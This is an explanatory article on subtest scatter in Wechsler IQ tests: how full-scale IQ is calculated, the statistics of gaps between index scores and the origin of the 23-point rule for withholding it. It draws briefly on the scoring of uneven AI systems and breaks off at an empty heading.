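# Subtest scatter: when clinicians refuse to interpret a full-scale IQ, and what follows for scoring uneven AI systems

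## What a full-scale IQ is and how it is computed

The Wechsler scales are intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time. The person does tasks such as defining words, copying patterns with blocks and repeating strings of digits. From the results, the psychologist works out several part scores and one overall score, the full-scale IQ (FSIQ). Psychologists call the spread among one person's part scores scatter. Sometimes the psychologist warns in the written report that the part scores are so far apart that the FSIQ is uninterpretable, meaning that nobody should read it as a measure of this person's overall ability.

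In some groups most children would get that warning. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome*, a systematic review of research on gifted and autistic children, describes 60 gifted children tested by Liratni and Pry. Their mean FSIQ was 135.1. In 87 percent of them the highest and lowest of the main part scores differed by more than 23 points, which in the review's words made the FSIQ "impossible to interpret". The threshold comes from a rule many clinicians learn, which is not to interpret an FSIQ when that gap reaches 23 points. Other clinicians use other thresholds, and some do not calculate the FSIQ at all when the gap is large. In *Intellectual Abilities of Children with Narcolepsy*, the neuropsychologists did not calculate an IQ when a child's verbal and perceptual scores differed by 15 points or more.

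The same question arises for AI systems. Testers often give a system a single overall score, although it may far outdo most people at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. If a 23-point gap is reason enough to withhold a child's overall score, it is not obvious why anyone should trust an overall score for a machine with much more uneven abilities.

### The current tests

Pearson publishes three Wechsler intelligence scales for different ages. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) covers ages 6 to 16, and the fifth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-5) covers ages 16 to 90. The third scale is for preschool children.

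The main IQ tests for adults and children now share a design. *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (Winter, Dale and colleagues, 2025) explains that the adult test, the WAIS-5, replaced a four-part structure with the five parts that the children's test already had, and cut the number of tasks used to compute the FSIQ from ten to seven. Pearson collected the comparison data for the WAIS-5 between February 2023 and January 2024.

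Pearson has not yet released the sixth edition of the children's test, the WISC-6. In the summer of 2026, its *Field Research Examiner* (2026), a newsletter for the psychologists who collect its test data, reported that the collection of comparison scores was half finished, with three to four months of testing assignments left. Pearson's *WISC 6 Canadian Edition Standardization Study (Examiner)* gives early 2027 as the end date for collecting the Canadian edition's scores. Clinicians therefore still use the WISC-V, and most of the evidence about scatter in children comes from it or its predecessor, the WISC-IV.

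### From raw score to FSIQ

Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Fifth Edition Score Report* (2014) provides a worked example of the steps. The publisher prepared this sample report to show clinicians what they will receive. It describes a boy aged 8 years and 10 months.

Each kind of task in the battery is a subtest, and each subtest first yields a raw score, roughly a count of points earned. A raw score means little by itself. The boy earned 25 points on Similarities, where the child explains what two words have in common, and 26 on Coding, where the child copies symbols under a time limit. For a boy his age, 25 is a good score on Similarities, but 26 is a rather weak one on Coding.

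To know this, the psychologist needs a norm group, a representative sample of people whose results the publisher uses to scale the test. *Intellectual Differences Between Boys and Girls, 35 Years of Evolution in France* (Grégoire, 2024) reports that the norm group for the French WISC-V was 517 boys and 532 girls aged 6 to 16. The test's developers chose them to match the census on age, gender, region and parents' education. The psychologist uses a table for the child's age to convert the raw score into a subtest score. Subtest scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two thirds of children score between 7 and 13. The boy's 25 on Similarities becomes a 12, and his 26 on Coding becomes an 8.

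The psychologist next computes an index score for each of five broad abilities. Verbal comprehension covers word knowledge and reasoning with words. Visual spatial ability is seeing how parts make up a pattern, and fluid reasoning is finding the rule in an unfamiliar problem. Working memory is holding information in mind while using it, and processing speed is working quickly through simple visual tasks. For each index, the psychologist adds two subtest scores and uses another table to convert the sum to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

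The FSIQ goes back to the subtests. The psychologist adds seven of them and converts that sum to the same 100-and-15 scale.

| Score | Subtest scores that go into it | Sum | Result | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension (VCI) | Similarities 12, Vocabulary 10 | 22 | 106 | 4.74 | 98–113 |
| Visual spatial (VSI) | Block Design 12, Visual Puzzles 12 | 24 | 111 | 4.24 | 102–118 |
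| Fluid reasoning (FRI) | Matrix Reasoning 8, Figure Weights 10 | 18 | 94 | 3.67 | 87–102 |
| Working memory (WMI) | Digit Span 7, Picture Span 7 | 14 | 82 | 4.24 | 76–91 |
| Processing speed (PSI) | Coding 8, Symbol Search 10 | 18 | 95 | 5.61 | 87–105 |
| Full-scale IQ (FSIQ) | Similarities 12, Vocabulary 10, Block Design 12, Matrix Reasoning 8, Figure Weights 10, Digit Span 7, Coding 8 | 67 | 97 | 3.00 | 91–103 |

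In the table, verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning each contribute two subtests to the FSIQ and the other three abilities contribute one each, so the first two count for more. Visual Puzzles, Picture Span and Symbol Search do not count towards the FSIQ. Each index has its own conversion table, so the same sum of subtest scores can give different index scores. For example, 18 converts to 94 for fluid reasoning but to 95 for processing speed.

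The boy's FSIQ of 97 is unremarkable, at the 42nd percentile, but his index score of 111 for visual spatial ability is 29 points higher than his 82 for working memory. Although the publisher chose him as its example, a clinician who followed the 23-point rule would decline to interpret his FSIQ.

### Measurement error

If a psychologist could test the same child many times, with no fatigue or practice effects, the scores would still vary a little. Their average is the child's true score, and their standard deviation is the standard error of measurement. In an example from *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average* (Schneider, 2016), a person has a true score of 85 on a test with a standard error of 5, so about 95 percent of the person's scores would fall between 75 and 95.

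Nobody can run that experiment, so publishers estimate the error from the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects true differences between people:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

An FSIQ standard error of 3.00 corresponds to a reliability of 0.96, and the processing speed standard error of 5.61 corresponds to a reliability of 0.86. The overall score is the most precise number on the boy's report. Adding scores together usually has this effect, because errors that push one subtest up and another down tend to cancel. In an example from "Composite Scores", a chapter of the online textbook *Individual Psychometrics*, three tests with reliabilities of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.76 combine into a total with a reliability of 0.92.

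The intervals in the table are slightly lopsided. The one for working memory runs from 6 points below the boy's score of 82 to 9 points above it. Pearson centres each interval on an estimate of the true score, which is always a little closer to 100 than the child's actual score, because a very low result probably includes some bad luck.

The standard error does not measure how much a child's own index scores differ, which matters more to the dispute over scatter. It is calculated for a whole group of children, so the same 3.00 applies to a boy whose index scores are all near 97 and to a boy whose scores range from 82 to 111. Clinicians who call an FSIQ uninterpretable usually mean that it may not describe anything in particular about the child, even if it would stay about the same on retesting.

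### Why psychologists add the scores at all

The main reason is that, across people, scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. People who know many words tend to do somewhat better than others at block patterns and digit strings, although there are plenty of exceptions. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and proposed that one general factor, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests.

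In modern terms, *g* is the statistical dimension that accounts for those positive correlations. It describes differences across many people, and a researcher can accept it without believing that any single thing in the brain produces it. The FSIQ is an estimate of *g* rather than *g* itself. A psychologist could add the seven scores even if they did not correlate, but the sum estimates *g* only because they do. Grégoire, who advised on the development of the WISC-V, holds that the total estimates *g* well when the tasks are numerous and varied enough, and says the test's developers chose the tasks with this aim.

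The five indexes are based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Some tests, such as two vocabulary tests or two tests of speed, correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone would predict. To account for this, the theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with many narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. The version that Grégoire describes has nine broad abilities, and the WISC-V measures five of them, one with each index.

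Some people who work with the hierarchy reject its top level, *g*, as Horn himself did. Winter and colleagues report that psychologists remain split over the FSIQ. Some argue that it overgeneralises because it merges starkly different abilities, while others praise its statistical qualities and give profiles little or no weight. Wechsler believed in *g* but built tests with many scales, which encouraged people to read the profile. Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Considerations for Sample Report* (2015), in its commentary on a second specimen child, describes the FSIQ as "typically considered the most representative indicator of general intellectual functioning" and then recommends looking at the separate abilities for a more thorough understanding.

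### Why the total is not the average

The FSIQ can differ a lot from the average of its parts, although many people, including some who read test reports for a living, assume the two are the same. The boy's working-memory scores show a smaller difference of the same kind. He scored 7 on both subtests, which is one standard deviation below the mean and equivalent to 85 on the index scale, but his working-memory index is 82.

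A total of imperfectly correlated scores lies further from the mean than the average of those scores, which Schneider calls the composite score extremity effect. On the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a rival battery, a person who scores 70 on all seven tests of general ability gets an overall score of about 61. Schneider admits that this would be absurd for height, since a person measured seven times at 5 feet 1 inch is not 4 feet 9.

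An IQ describes a person's rank in the norm group, and this determines how it is calculated. For example, a person might score 130 on each of five tests that have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, with every pair of tests correlated at 0.5.

1. The five scores sum to 650. The average person's sum is 500, so this person is 150 points above the mean.
2. To judge how unusual 150 points is, one needs the standard deviation of the sum. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its parts. Here there are five variances of 15² = 225, which make 1,125, and twenty covariances of 0.5 × 225 = 112.5, which make 2,250. Together they come to 3,375, whose square root is 58.1.
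3. The person is therefore 150 / 58.1 = 2.58 standard deviations above the mean.
4. On the IQ scale that is 100 + 2.58 × 15 = 138.7, or about 139.

This is because few people score high on everything. About one person in 44 scores 130 or more on a given test, but most of them score lower on the other four, and only about one person in 200 reaches a sum of 650. Schneider shows the same effect with two real vocabulary tests. Children who scored exactly 70 on the first averaged 78 on the second, so a child with 70 on both is rarer than a child with 70 on one.

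The weaker the positive correlations among the tests (the positive manifold), the further the total can be from the individual scores. If the five tests correlated perfectly, scoring 130 on each would give a total of 130, because the second to fifth tests would add no information. If they did not correlate at all, the total would be 167.

The effect almost vanishes near the middle of the scale. The specimen boy's five index scores average 97.6, and his FSIQ is 97. The effect is clear among gifted children. The four index means in Liratni and Pry's sample were 140.6, 120.9, 121.7 and 113.4, which average about 124, while the mean FSIQ was 135. The arithmetic pushes high totals above the average of the indexes, so an FSIQ more than ten points above three of the four indexes isn't necessarily a mistake.

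### High scores make up for low ones

The calculation uses only the sum of the scores. Scores of 150, 140, 130, 120 and 110 also add up to 650 and so also give 139, although the highest and lowest are 40 points apart. A total like this is a compensatory score, because a high part score can make up for a low one. Other ways of combining results do not allow this. For example, a learner driver who fails the road test cannot make up for it with a perfect score on the written test.

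The scores of Pearson's two example children show compensation within a single index. The boy scored 12 on both Block Design and Visual Puzzles. The girl, who is almost the same age, scored 9 on Block Design and 15 on Visual Puzzles. Both sums are 24, so both children have a visual spatial index of 111, with an interval of 102 to 118. Yet Pearson describes the gap between the girl's two scores as clinically meaningful and reports that only 2 percent of comparable children have one as large. It suggests that she may be weaker at tasks that involve her hands than at spatial reasoning itself.

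With seven subtests, far more combinations of scores give the same total. The boy's sum of 67 gave him an FSIQ of 97. A child with four 10s and three 9s would also get 97, as would a child with two 19s (the highest possible score), two 10s and three 3s. A teacher would probably describe the three children differently.

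## How gaps between scores are measured, and how common large ones are

The 29-point gap between the boy's visual spatial and working-memory indexes might matter for any of three reasons. It may be too large to attribute to measurement error, it may be rare among children, or it may be lasting, so that he would show it again if retested in a few years. People use "significant" loosely for all three, but a gap can easily meet one criterion and not the others.

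### Larger than measurement error

Each index score contains some error, and subtracting one score from another does not remove it. If the two errors are independent, their variances add. The critical difference is the gap that error alone would seldom exceed:

critical difference = 1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of measurement of the two scores. If a child's two true scores were equal, the observed scores would differ by more than this in 5 percent of testings.

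The boy's visual spatial and working-memory indexes each have a standard error of 4.24. Squaring both errors, adding them and taking the square root gives about 6, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives about 11.8. The gap between his scores is nearly two and a half times as large, so measurement error is a very poor explanation for it.

Pearson's report on the boy uses a stricter significance level of 1 percent, which replaces 1.96 with 2.58 and raises the critical difference to 15.47. At that level, three of the ten pairs of indexes differ significantly. Another sample report, Pearson's *WISC-V Score Report*, uses the 5 percent level and gives a critical difference of 11.75 for the same pair. With that report's critical values, six of the boy's pairs would differ significantly.

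The largest critical value in either report is 18.95 points, for verbal comprehension against processing speed at the 1 percent level. Any gap that triggers the 23-point rule is therefore statistically significant.

The 5 percent chance applies only to a pair the clinician picked before looking at the scores. The gap between the highest and lowest index is the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of indexes. If a child's five true scores were equal and their standard errors were about the same, the child would still have roughly a 29 percent chance of showing at least one significant difference. To bring that chance back down to 5 percent, a clinician would have to require about 17 points between the highest and lowest index. A gap of 23 points exceeds even that threshold, so the correction does not show that such gaps are mostly noise.

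Even when measurement error is ruled out, a gap between indexes may not reflect a difference in the broad abilities they are supposed to measure, because each index's two subtests also draw on narrower skills. For example, Digit Span probably depends more on memory for words and Picture Span more on memory for images. De Jong (2023), in *The validity of WISC-V profiles of strengths and weaknesses*, simulated a million children from the published structure of the Dutch WISC-V and compared each index with the child's average on all ten main subtests. When an index was significantly low, the broad ability behind it was also low in only 40 to 73 percent of cases, with the lowest rate for fluid reasoning and the highest for processing speed. When an index was not significantly low, the broad ability was still low in around three in ten cases.

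Part of this mismatch comes from using cut-offs, since a simulated child can fall just below the line on one measure and just above it on the other. The makeup of the difference scores also contributes. For fluid reasoning, de Jong found that skills specific to the two subtests accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the difference score, and the broad ability for less than 9 percent. When a clinician reads a significant gap as a weakness in fluid reasoning, the weakness could instead be in skills specific to those subtests.

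### Rare or ordinary

The statistical significance of a gap depends on how precise the test is. With a perfectly precise test, a gap of one point would be significant. Whether a gap is unusual depends on its base rate, the share of the norm group with a gap at least as large.

We can estimate roughly what gaps to expect without norm tables. If the five indexes all correlate with each other at the same value, r, then each of a child's index scores consists of a part that all five share and a part unique to that index.

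1. The shared part raises or lowers all five scores together, so it cancels out when one subtracts the lowest score from the highest.
2. The separate parts are independent of each other and have a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − r).
3. The highest and lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average.

The expected gap between a child's highest and lowest index is therefore:

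expected gap = 2.33 × 15 × √(1 − r)

If r is 0.5, the average gap is about 25 points, and about 54 percent of children would have a gap of at least 23 points, the threshold. Gaps this large are common because they are measured between the highest and lowest of five scores. Only about 7 percent of children score at least 23 points, or about 1.5 standard deviations, above the mean on any one index.

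Published results for the American WISC-V suggest that 0.5 is close enough. In de Jong's breakdown, the share of an index's variance that *g* accounts for ranges from 19 percent for processing speed to 62 percent for fluid reasoning. If two indexes have only *g* in common, as the model behind the breakdown assumes, their correlation is the square root of the product of their two shares. This gives correlations from 0.30, for working memory with processing speed, to 0.61, for visual spatial ability with fluid reasoning. The average is 0.47, and using that in the earlier formula in place of 0.5 gives about 25 points.

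The expected gap also grows with the number of scores, as the same calculation shows for scores on the index scale that correlate at 0.5:

| Number of scores compared | Expected gap between highest and lowest | People with a gap of 23 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 13% |
| 4 | 22 | 42% |
| 5 | 25 | 54% |
| 10 | 33 | 88% |

The WISC-IV had four indexes and the WISC-V has five. A clinician who kept the 23-point threshold when the new edition came out would have rejected more FSIQs, even if the children were no more uneven than before.

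On the boy's report, Pearson gives a base rate of 3.0 percent for his 29-point gap. This is the share of children of similar overall ability whose visual spatial index is at least 29 points above their working-memory index. It is consistent with the calculation, since the simple model gives 2.7 percent for the same share. But nobody had singled out that pair in advance. Any of the ten pairs could have produced the boy's largest gap, in either direction, and about 30 percent of children have some pair at least 29 points apart. A parent who reads "3.0%" will probably conclude that the boy is much more unusual than he is.

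The boy's scatter is above average across indexes but below average across subtests. Applying the same reasoning to the subtest correlations in de Jong's breakdown suggests that a typical child's best and worst scores on the ten main subtests are about 7 points apart. His subtest scores run from 7 to 12, a gap of 5. The two measures can differ like this because his two lowest subtest scores are both in working memory and two of his highest are both in visual spatial ability, so the differences add up when the subtests are combined into indexes.

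Significant differences between indexes are common for the same reason that large gaps are. When two indexes correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about 43 percent of children exceed a critical difference of 11.75 points. The average child should have about four differences, out of ten pairs, that are significant at the 5 percent level.

Significant gaps between indexes are also common in adults. Takeda, Nakashima and Tsuji (2020), in *Discrepancies in Wechsler Adult Intelligent Scale III profile*, gave an earlier version of the adult test, with four indexes, to 40 people recruited from companies, universities and other institutions in Japan. Of the 40, 36 had at least one difference between two indexes that was significant at the 5 percent level. That is about what the arithmetic predicts, though the researchers had not expected flat profiles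 to be so rare and called this their most striking finding.

A long list of significant gaps may also contain little information. The child in Pearson's other specimen report scored 133, 132 and 131 on verbal comprehension, visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning, but 94 on working memory and 100 on processing speed. Six of the ten pairs of scores differ significantly, by 31 to 39 points, and each consists of one of the three high scores and one of the two low ones. A clinician who discussed the six gaps separately would mostly be repeating that the first three scores are much higher than the other two.

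That child's report also shows how much the base rate depends on the comparison group. Pearson gives a base rate of 9.0 percent for the child's 33-point lead of verbal comprehension over processing speed, again among children of similar ability. Among all children, it would be about 3 percent if the two indexes correlate at 0.33, as de Jong's breakdown implies. Processing speed correlates weakly with the other indexes, so it tends to lag in children with very high overall scores. Large gaps are therefore more common in gifted children than in children overall.

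The most direct way to tell whether a child's scatter is rare is to count highest-minus-lowest gaps in the norm group. Mandolesi, Vezzani and colleagues did this for the Italian WISC-V in *Analysis of the rarity of differences in FSIQ in the Italian sample* (2024) and used the results to set thresholds for rare gaps. In the simple model, such a threshold is far above 23 points, since one child in ten would have a gap of 37 points or more and one in twenty a gap of 41 or more. Mandolesi and colleagues, three of whom adapted the test for Italy, add that clinicians should not call an FSIQ uninterpretable even when the gap is rare.

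### Whether the gap will be there next time

A difference between two scores is less reliable than the scores themselves. If the two scores have the same standard deviation, the reliability of the difference is:

reliability of the difference = (average reliability of the two scores − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

The boy's visual spatial and working-memory indexes each have a reliability of 0.92. If they correlate at 0.5, the difference between them has a reliability of (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84. The difference is less reliable than either score because subtraction removes the true-score variance they share but leaves the measurement error in both. Its reliability falls further as the correlation rises, and would be only 0.60 at a correlation of 0.8.

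Watkins and Canivez (2022), in *Assessing the Psychometric Utility of IQ Scores*, use 0.80 as the minimum reliability for decisions about individuals and suggest 0.90 might be preferable. The difference score's reliability of 0.84 meets that minimum but is well below the FSIQ's 0.96. A reliability of 0.84 also means the boy's true gap is probably smaller than the 29 points he showed. The best estimate is 0.84 × 29, or about 24 points.

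But this kind of reliability mostly reflects how consistent scores are within a single testing. It leaves out most of what can change between testings, such as how well the child slept, whether the child liked the examiner, and several years of growing up. Overall ability scores stay quite stable despite these changes. *Long-Term Stability of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children-Third Edition* (Canivez and Watkins, 1998) reports a correlation of 0.91 between the two FSIQs of 667 students whom psychologists had evaluated twice for special education, 2.87 years apart on average. For cognitive tests in general, *Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) combined 205 longitudinal studies and found an average correlation of 0.76 over five years for people aged 20. Stability was low in preschool children and rose rapidly after that.

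Gaps between scores are much less stable than the scores themselves. Researchers retested 225 children and adolescents from an outpatient neuropsychological clinic with the WISC-V, after an average of 2.6 years. The group's mean scores hardly changed. Retest correlations were above 0.80 for the FSIQ and the verbal comprehension and visual spatial indexes, but not for the other three indexes. For differences among each child's own scores, the average retest correlation was 0.36 for index and other composite scores and 0.26 for subtests.

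They also checked whether children with unusual differences or marked scatter at the first testing had them again at the second, and mostly they did not. Agreement between the two testings ranged from 0.03 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers concluded that none of these within-person measures was stable enough for confident clinical decisions. A study of autistic children found a similar contrast on the WISC-IV. From age 11, their FSIQ and index scores were stable over the long term, but the gaps between indexes were less so.

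The formula helps explain the drop from 0.84 to 0.36. If two indexes each had a retest correlation of 0.70 and correlated with each other at 0.5, the difference between them would have a retest correlation of about 0.40. Modest instability in each index is enough to make the gap between them very unstable. If the boy's gap behaved like the average difference in the clinic sample, the best guess for the gap at his next testing would be about 10 points, which would not be significant at the 5 percent level.

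Some of this instability may be real change. A child's working memory might catch up, or treatment might help, and in that case the first result was correct at the time. Children who return to a clinic for a second assessment are also not typical of children in general. A retest after a few weeks would better separate error from development. But the reason a gap went away matters little to a clinician who is planning several years of support.

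### Scatter as a diagnostic sign

Even if most people have uneven scores, scatter could still help with diagnosis if people with a disorder have more of it. Takeda and colleagues tested this by comparing their 40 controls with 50 adults who had attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They counted scatter as abnormal if a person's highest and lowest scores were at least 8 points apart, measured separately for the verbal subtests and for the performance subtests, which use pictures, blocks and symbols.

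Nineteen of the adults with ADHD had abnormal verbal scatter, compared with ten of the controls. Sixteen of the adults with ADHD and seven of the controls had abnormal performance scatter. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers summarise the results as 35 percent of the adults with ADHD against 20 percent of the controls.

With groups this small, that is weak evidence that no difference exists. If the true rates were 35 and 20 percent, a study of this size would miss the difference more often than not. But even if those rates were right, scatter would be a poor diagnostic sign. Estimates of how many adults have ADHD range from 2 to 5 percent. At 5 percent, a group of 1,000 adults would include 50 with ADHD. About 18 of them would have abnormal scatter, and so would 190 of the 950 adults without ADHD. Only about 8 percent of the people with abnormal scatter would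 have ADHD, which is not much better than picking adults at random.

Takeda and colleagues cite earlier work by Ryan, who found that people with brain damage had no more subtest scatter overall than the norm group. Uneven profiles are common in clinics. Slaughter (2023), in *Structural and Incremental Validity of the Full-Scale IQ*, classed 616 of 1,211 people referred to a university clinic as having significant variability among their adult index scores. This figure is not striking, because uneven profiles are common outside clinics too.

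The direction of a gap may be more informative than its size. In the ADHD study, 35 of the 50 patients had a significant gap between verbal comprehension and working memory, a significantly higher proportion than the 15 of 40 controls. The patients tended to be weaker on working memory, as theories of ADHD would predict. However, the gap was also common among controls, the researchers made many comparisons, and many of the patients had symptoms of depression, which may have lowered some of their scores.

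In research on specific learning disorders, cut-offs based on patterns of strengths and weaknesses tend to produce few false positives, but they miss many of the children who have a disorder.

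## How the rule against interpreting the full-scale IQ arose and how it is applied

Psychologists interpreted scatter decades before anyone proposed a threshold for setting the FSIQ aside. In the 1930s some took widely spread scores as a sign of mental illness, because they supposed that a healthy person's scores would be close together. According to Slaughter, Wechsler published his first adult test in 1939 and two years later added a chapter on making diagnoses from patterns of scores. In 1945 Rapaport and colleagues, working in the psychoanalytic tradition, built a system for diagnosing psychiatric disorders from a person's high and low scores.

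Studies in the early 1950s gave the idea little support, but universities went on teaching it. Alan Kaufman, who later had a major influence on how clinicians interpret the Wechsler tests, was a doctoral student at Columbia in the late 1960s. In the foreword to Kaufman, Raiford and Coalson (2016), *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-V*, he recalls being taught that a person who repeats digits better backwards than forwards is showing "negativism". He was also taught to watch for hysteria, narcissism or psychopathic character disorder in anyone of at least average intelligence who did much better on the nonverbal tasks than on the verbal ones.

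### From the total to the profile

In 1968 Kaufman joined the company that published the Wechsler tests, and he later spent four years working with Wechsler on a revision of the children's test. His first boss there, Alexander Wesman, gave him a copy of his own article, "Intelligent Testing". In it, Wesman argued that the label on a test mattered little compared with how people used the scores to change someone's life.

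Kaufman liked the philosophy but had no method for applying it. He got one from his wife, Nadeen Kaufman, who was training at a clinic for learning disabilities. Students there tested a child in the morning, formed hypotheses over lunch, tested the child again in the afternoon and gave the parents a list of strategies the same day. They looked for strengths that might help the child get around the weaknesses. Kaufman combined this approach with the statistics he had learned and published the result in 1979 as *Intelligent Testing with the WISC-R*.

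A clinician who followed the book began with the FSIQ and worked down to the subtests, but gave the pattern of scores more weight than the total. The book came at a good time, because specialists in learning disabilities and neuropsychology wanted a profile of scores and the main rival test, the Stanford-Binet, offered only one number. Clinicians began using scatter to explain why a child struggled at school.

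Kaufman concedes that the early method had flaws. When several subtests were high or low together, clinicians were supposed to look for an ability that those subtests shared. Nobody had validated these shared abilities, and most came from theories of the 1970s that did not last. In 1990 McDermott and colleagues reviewed the evidence and urged psychologists to "just say no" to interpreting subtests. Defenders of profile analysis turned to the index scores, which are more reliable than subtest scores. This left psychologists arguing over whether the indexes or the FSIQ should take priority.

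### How 23 points became the threshold

In 1998, Prifitera, Weiss and Saklofske recommended that clinicians not interpret the FSIQ when the gap between verbal and nonverbal scores was extreme, meaning one found in less than about 10 percent of the population, according to *IQ interpretation for children with flat and variable test profiles* (Fiorello, Hale and colleagues, 2002). Jerome Sattler, in his 2001 textbook on assessing children, cautioned that the FSIQ may misrepresent a child whose verbal and nonverbal scores differ significantly. But he added that no empirical evidence showed when a clinician should leave it out of a report or an eligibility decision.

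Dawn Flanagan and Kaufman set a fixed threshold in *Essentials of WISC-IV Assessment* (2004), a handbook for clinicians. If a child's highest and lowest index scores were 23 or more points apart, the clinician was to consider the FSIQ invalid and not interpret it. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations (22.5 points), rounded up.

The new threshold looks similar to the 1998 one but applies to far more people, because it is used with a different pair of scores. A gap of 23 points between two indexes chosen in advance is nearly as rare as the gaps Prifitera and colleagues had in mind. But Flanagan and Kaufman compared the highest index with the lowest, and gaps that large are common between those two. After the WISC-V added a fifth index, the warning applied to about half of all children, though it was meant for unusual ones.

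Fiorello and colleagues used an even lower threshold, classing a child's profile as variable if any two indexes differed by a statistically significant amount. By that criterion, 707 of 873 children from the norm group (81 percent) had variable profiles. They accepted that the FSIQ may therefore not adequately represent general ability in about four-fifths of typical children. Given figures like these, Slaughter asks why the FSIQ exists at all if it is invalid more than half the time.

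These thresholds rest on the idea that large scatter makes the overall score unfit for interpretation. McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score in the Presence of Significant Factor Score Variability*, called this the variability hypothesis and tested it.

### The decision sequence

Flanagan and Kaufman gave clinicians a routine as well as a number, and universities taught versions of the routine for other Wechsler tests. *WAIS Interpretation* (Grieve, 2020), a set of slides for a course at Western Kentucky University, applies it to the WAIS-IV, the adult test of the time, which had four indexes. The overall score can be either the FSIQ or the General Ability Index (GAI), a composite that leaves out working memory and processing speed.

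1. Subtract the lowest index from the highest. If the difference is less than 23 points, interpret the FSIQ as the person's overall ability.
2. If the difference is 23 points or more, see whether the GAI will do instead. Subtract the lower of the verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning indexes from the higher. If they are less than 23 points apart, interpret the GAI as overall ability.
3. If they are 23 or more points apart, interpret neither overall score and describe the indexes one at a time.
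4. Some clinicians then check each index as well. If its highest and lowest subtest scores are 5 or more points apart, they do not treat the index as a measure of a single ability.

The 5 points in the last step are again one and a half standard deviations, this time on the subtest scale. According to Grieve, even if an index fails this step, the clinician may still be able to generalise about the ability it measures when all the index's subtest scores are above 11 or all are below 9.

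Grieve justifies the second step by saying that the verbal and perceptual subtests are usually the best measures of *g*, and the memory and speed subtests usually the worst. If the memory or speed scores differ greatly from the rest, the clinician can drop them and still have an overall score.

The boy in Pearson's sample report, who has an FSIQ of 97, fails the first step because his indexes range from 82 to 111. The second step compares three indexes in his case, because the WISC-V divides perceptual reasoning into visual spatial ability and fluid reasoning. His scores on these three are 106, 111 and 94, a range of 17 points, so he passes. His GAI would come from the five FSIQ subtests that remain after Digit Span and Coding are dropped. Their scores sum to 52, compared with an average of 50, which gives a GAI of about 103 if the subtests correlate at about 0.5. The clinician would therefore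 replace the 97 with about 103, and working memory, the boy's weakest ability, would no longer count towards his overall score.

Pearson's sample child with three indexes above 130 but much lower working memory and processing speed also fails the first step. That child passes the second because the three remaining indexes span only 2 points, which makes the profile very well suited to the GAI. The girl who scored 9 on Block Design and 15 on Visual Puzzles would fail the fourth step. The clinician would set aside her visual spatial index of 111, as with the boy's FSIQ, and be left with two subtest scores.

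The result can also depend on how the publisher groups the tasks. If the boy's visual spatial and fluid reasoning subtests had formed one index, as similar tasks did on older editions, he would have scored about 103 on it. His highest index would then have been 106, for verbal comprehension, and his range would have been 24 points instead of 29. He would still have failed, but a range 2 points smaller would have passed. The standard error of measurement for a difference between two indexes is about 6 points, so a pass or fail this close to the line is largely luck.

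Grieve makes an exception to the sequence. When a diagnosis such as intellectual disability or a place in a gifted programme depends on a global score, Grieve says the clinician should always interpret one, using clinical judgement to choose between the FSIQ and the GAI. This advice is practical, but it fits badly with the claim that the FSIQ is invalid, because an agency's need for a global score doesn't make an invalid one valid. The exception makes more sense if the FSIQ of someone with uneven scores still carries information but leaves a lot out.

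### The case for the rule

The best argument for the rule is that a full-scale IQ can mislead the people who use it. A girl who scores 130 for verbal comprehension, 70 for working memory and about 100 on everything else would have a full-scale IQ of around 105. That figure is accurate as a sum, but a teacher who heard only that would expect her to have an ordinary vocabulary and to remember instructions as well as her classmates do, and would be wrong about both.

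Her talent and her disability would also hide each other. The teacher might put her forgotten instructions down to carelessness because she talks well, and the forgetting might keep anyone from thinking to give her harder books. She would get neither extra help nor extra challenge, and the more extreme both scores were, the more she would lose. Clinicians do see children like this, and one of the case reports that Kaufman and colleagues include is about an eight-year-old who is gifted and has dyslexia.

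Fiorello and colleagues add a neurological argument. They cite a brain-imaging study by Riccio and Hynd in which children with a smaller left planum temporale, an area associated with language comprehension, had nonverbal indexes more than 15 points above their verbal ones. If a gap between scores can correspond to a difference in the brain, averaging the scores discards real information. However, clinicians cannot use a group finding about one kind of gap to determine whether a particular child's gap is real, and most gaps are much less stable than they would be if they reflected a fixed anatomical feature.

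The purpose of the testing also matters. Slaughter reports that Decker and colleagues think an assessment should work out how a learning problem shows itself and what might help. Parents rarely need a psychologist to tell them that their child is about average. They want to know why the child finds reading so hard, and they cannot learn that from an overall score.

I find no weakness in the argument that a clinician should report the parts.

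The girl's teacher was misled because nobody passed on the index scores, and a clinician can prevent that by printing them beside the FSIQ, as Pearson's reports already do. To justify calling the FSIQ invalid and withholding it, one would also have to show that it measures something different in people with uneven scores, or that it predicts less about them. Fiorello and colleagues argued for the first. *Elevated Scatter in WISC-V IQ Profiles Weakens the Validity of FSIQ*, a conference poster by Kim, Levine and colleagues (2025), argued for the second in young people with neurodevelopmental disorders, although most earlier studies of prediction had reached the opposite conclusion.

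The argument about unlike abilities also applies to the scores that make up the full-scale IQ. An index is a total of unlike subtests, and a subtest is a total of items, some of which a child may pass while failing easier ones. If unevenness among the parts were enough to invalidate a total, few scores at any level would be valid.

### What the authorities advise now

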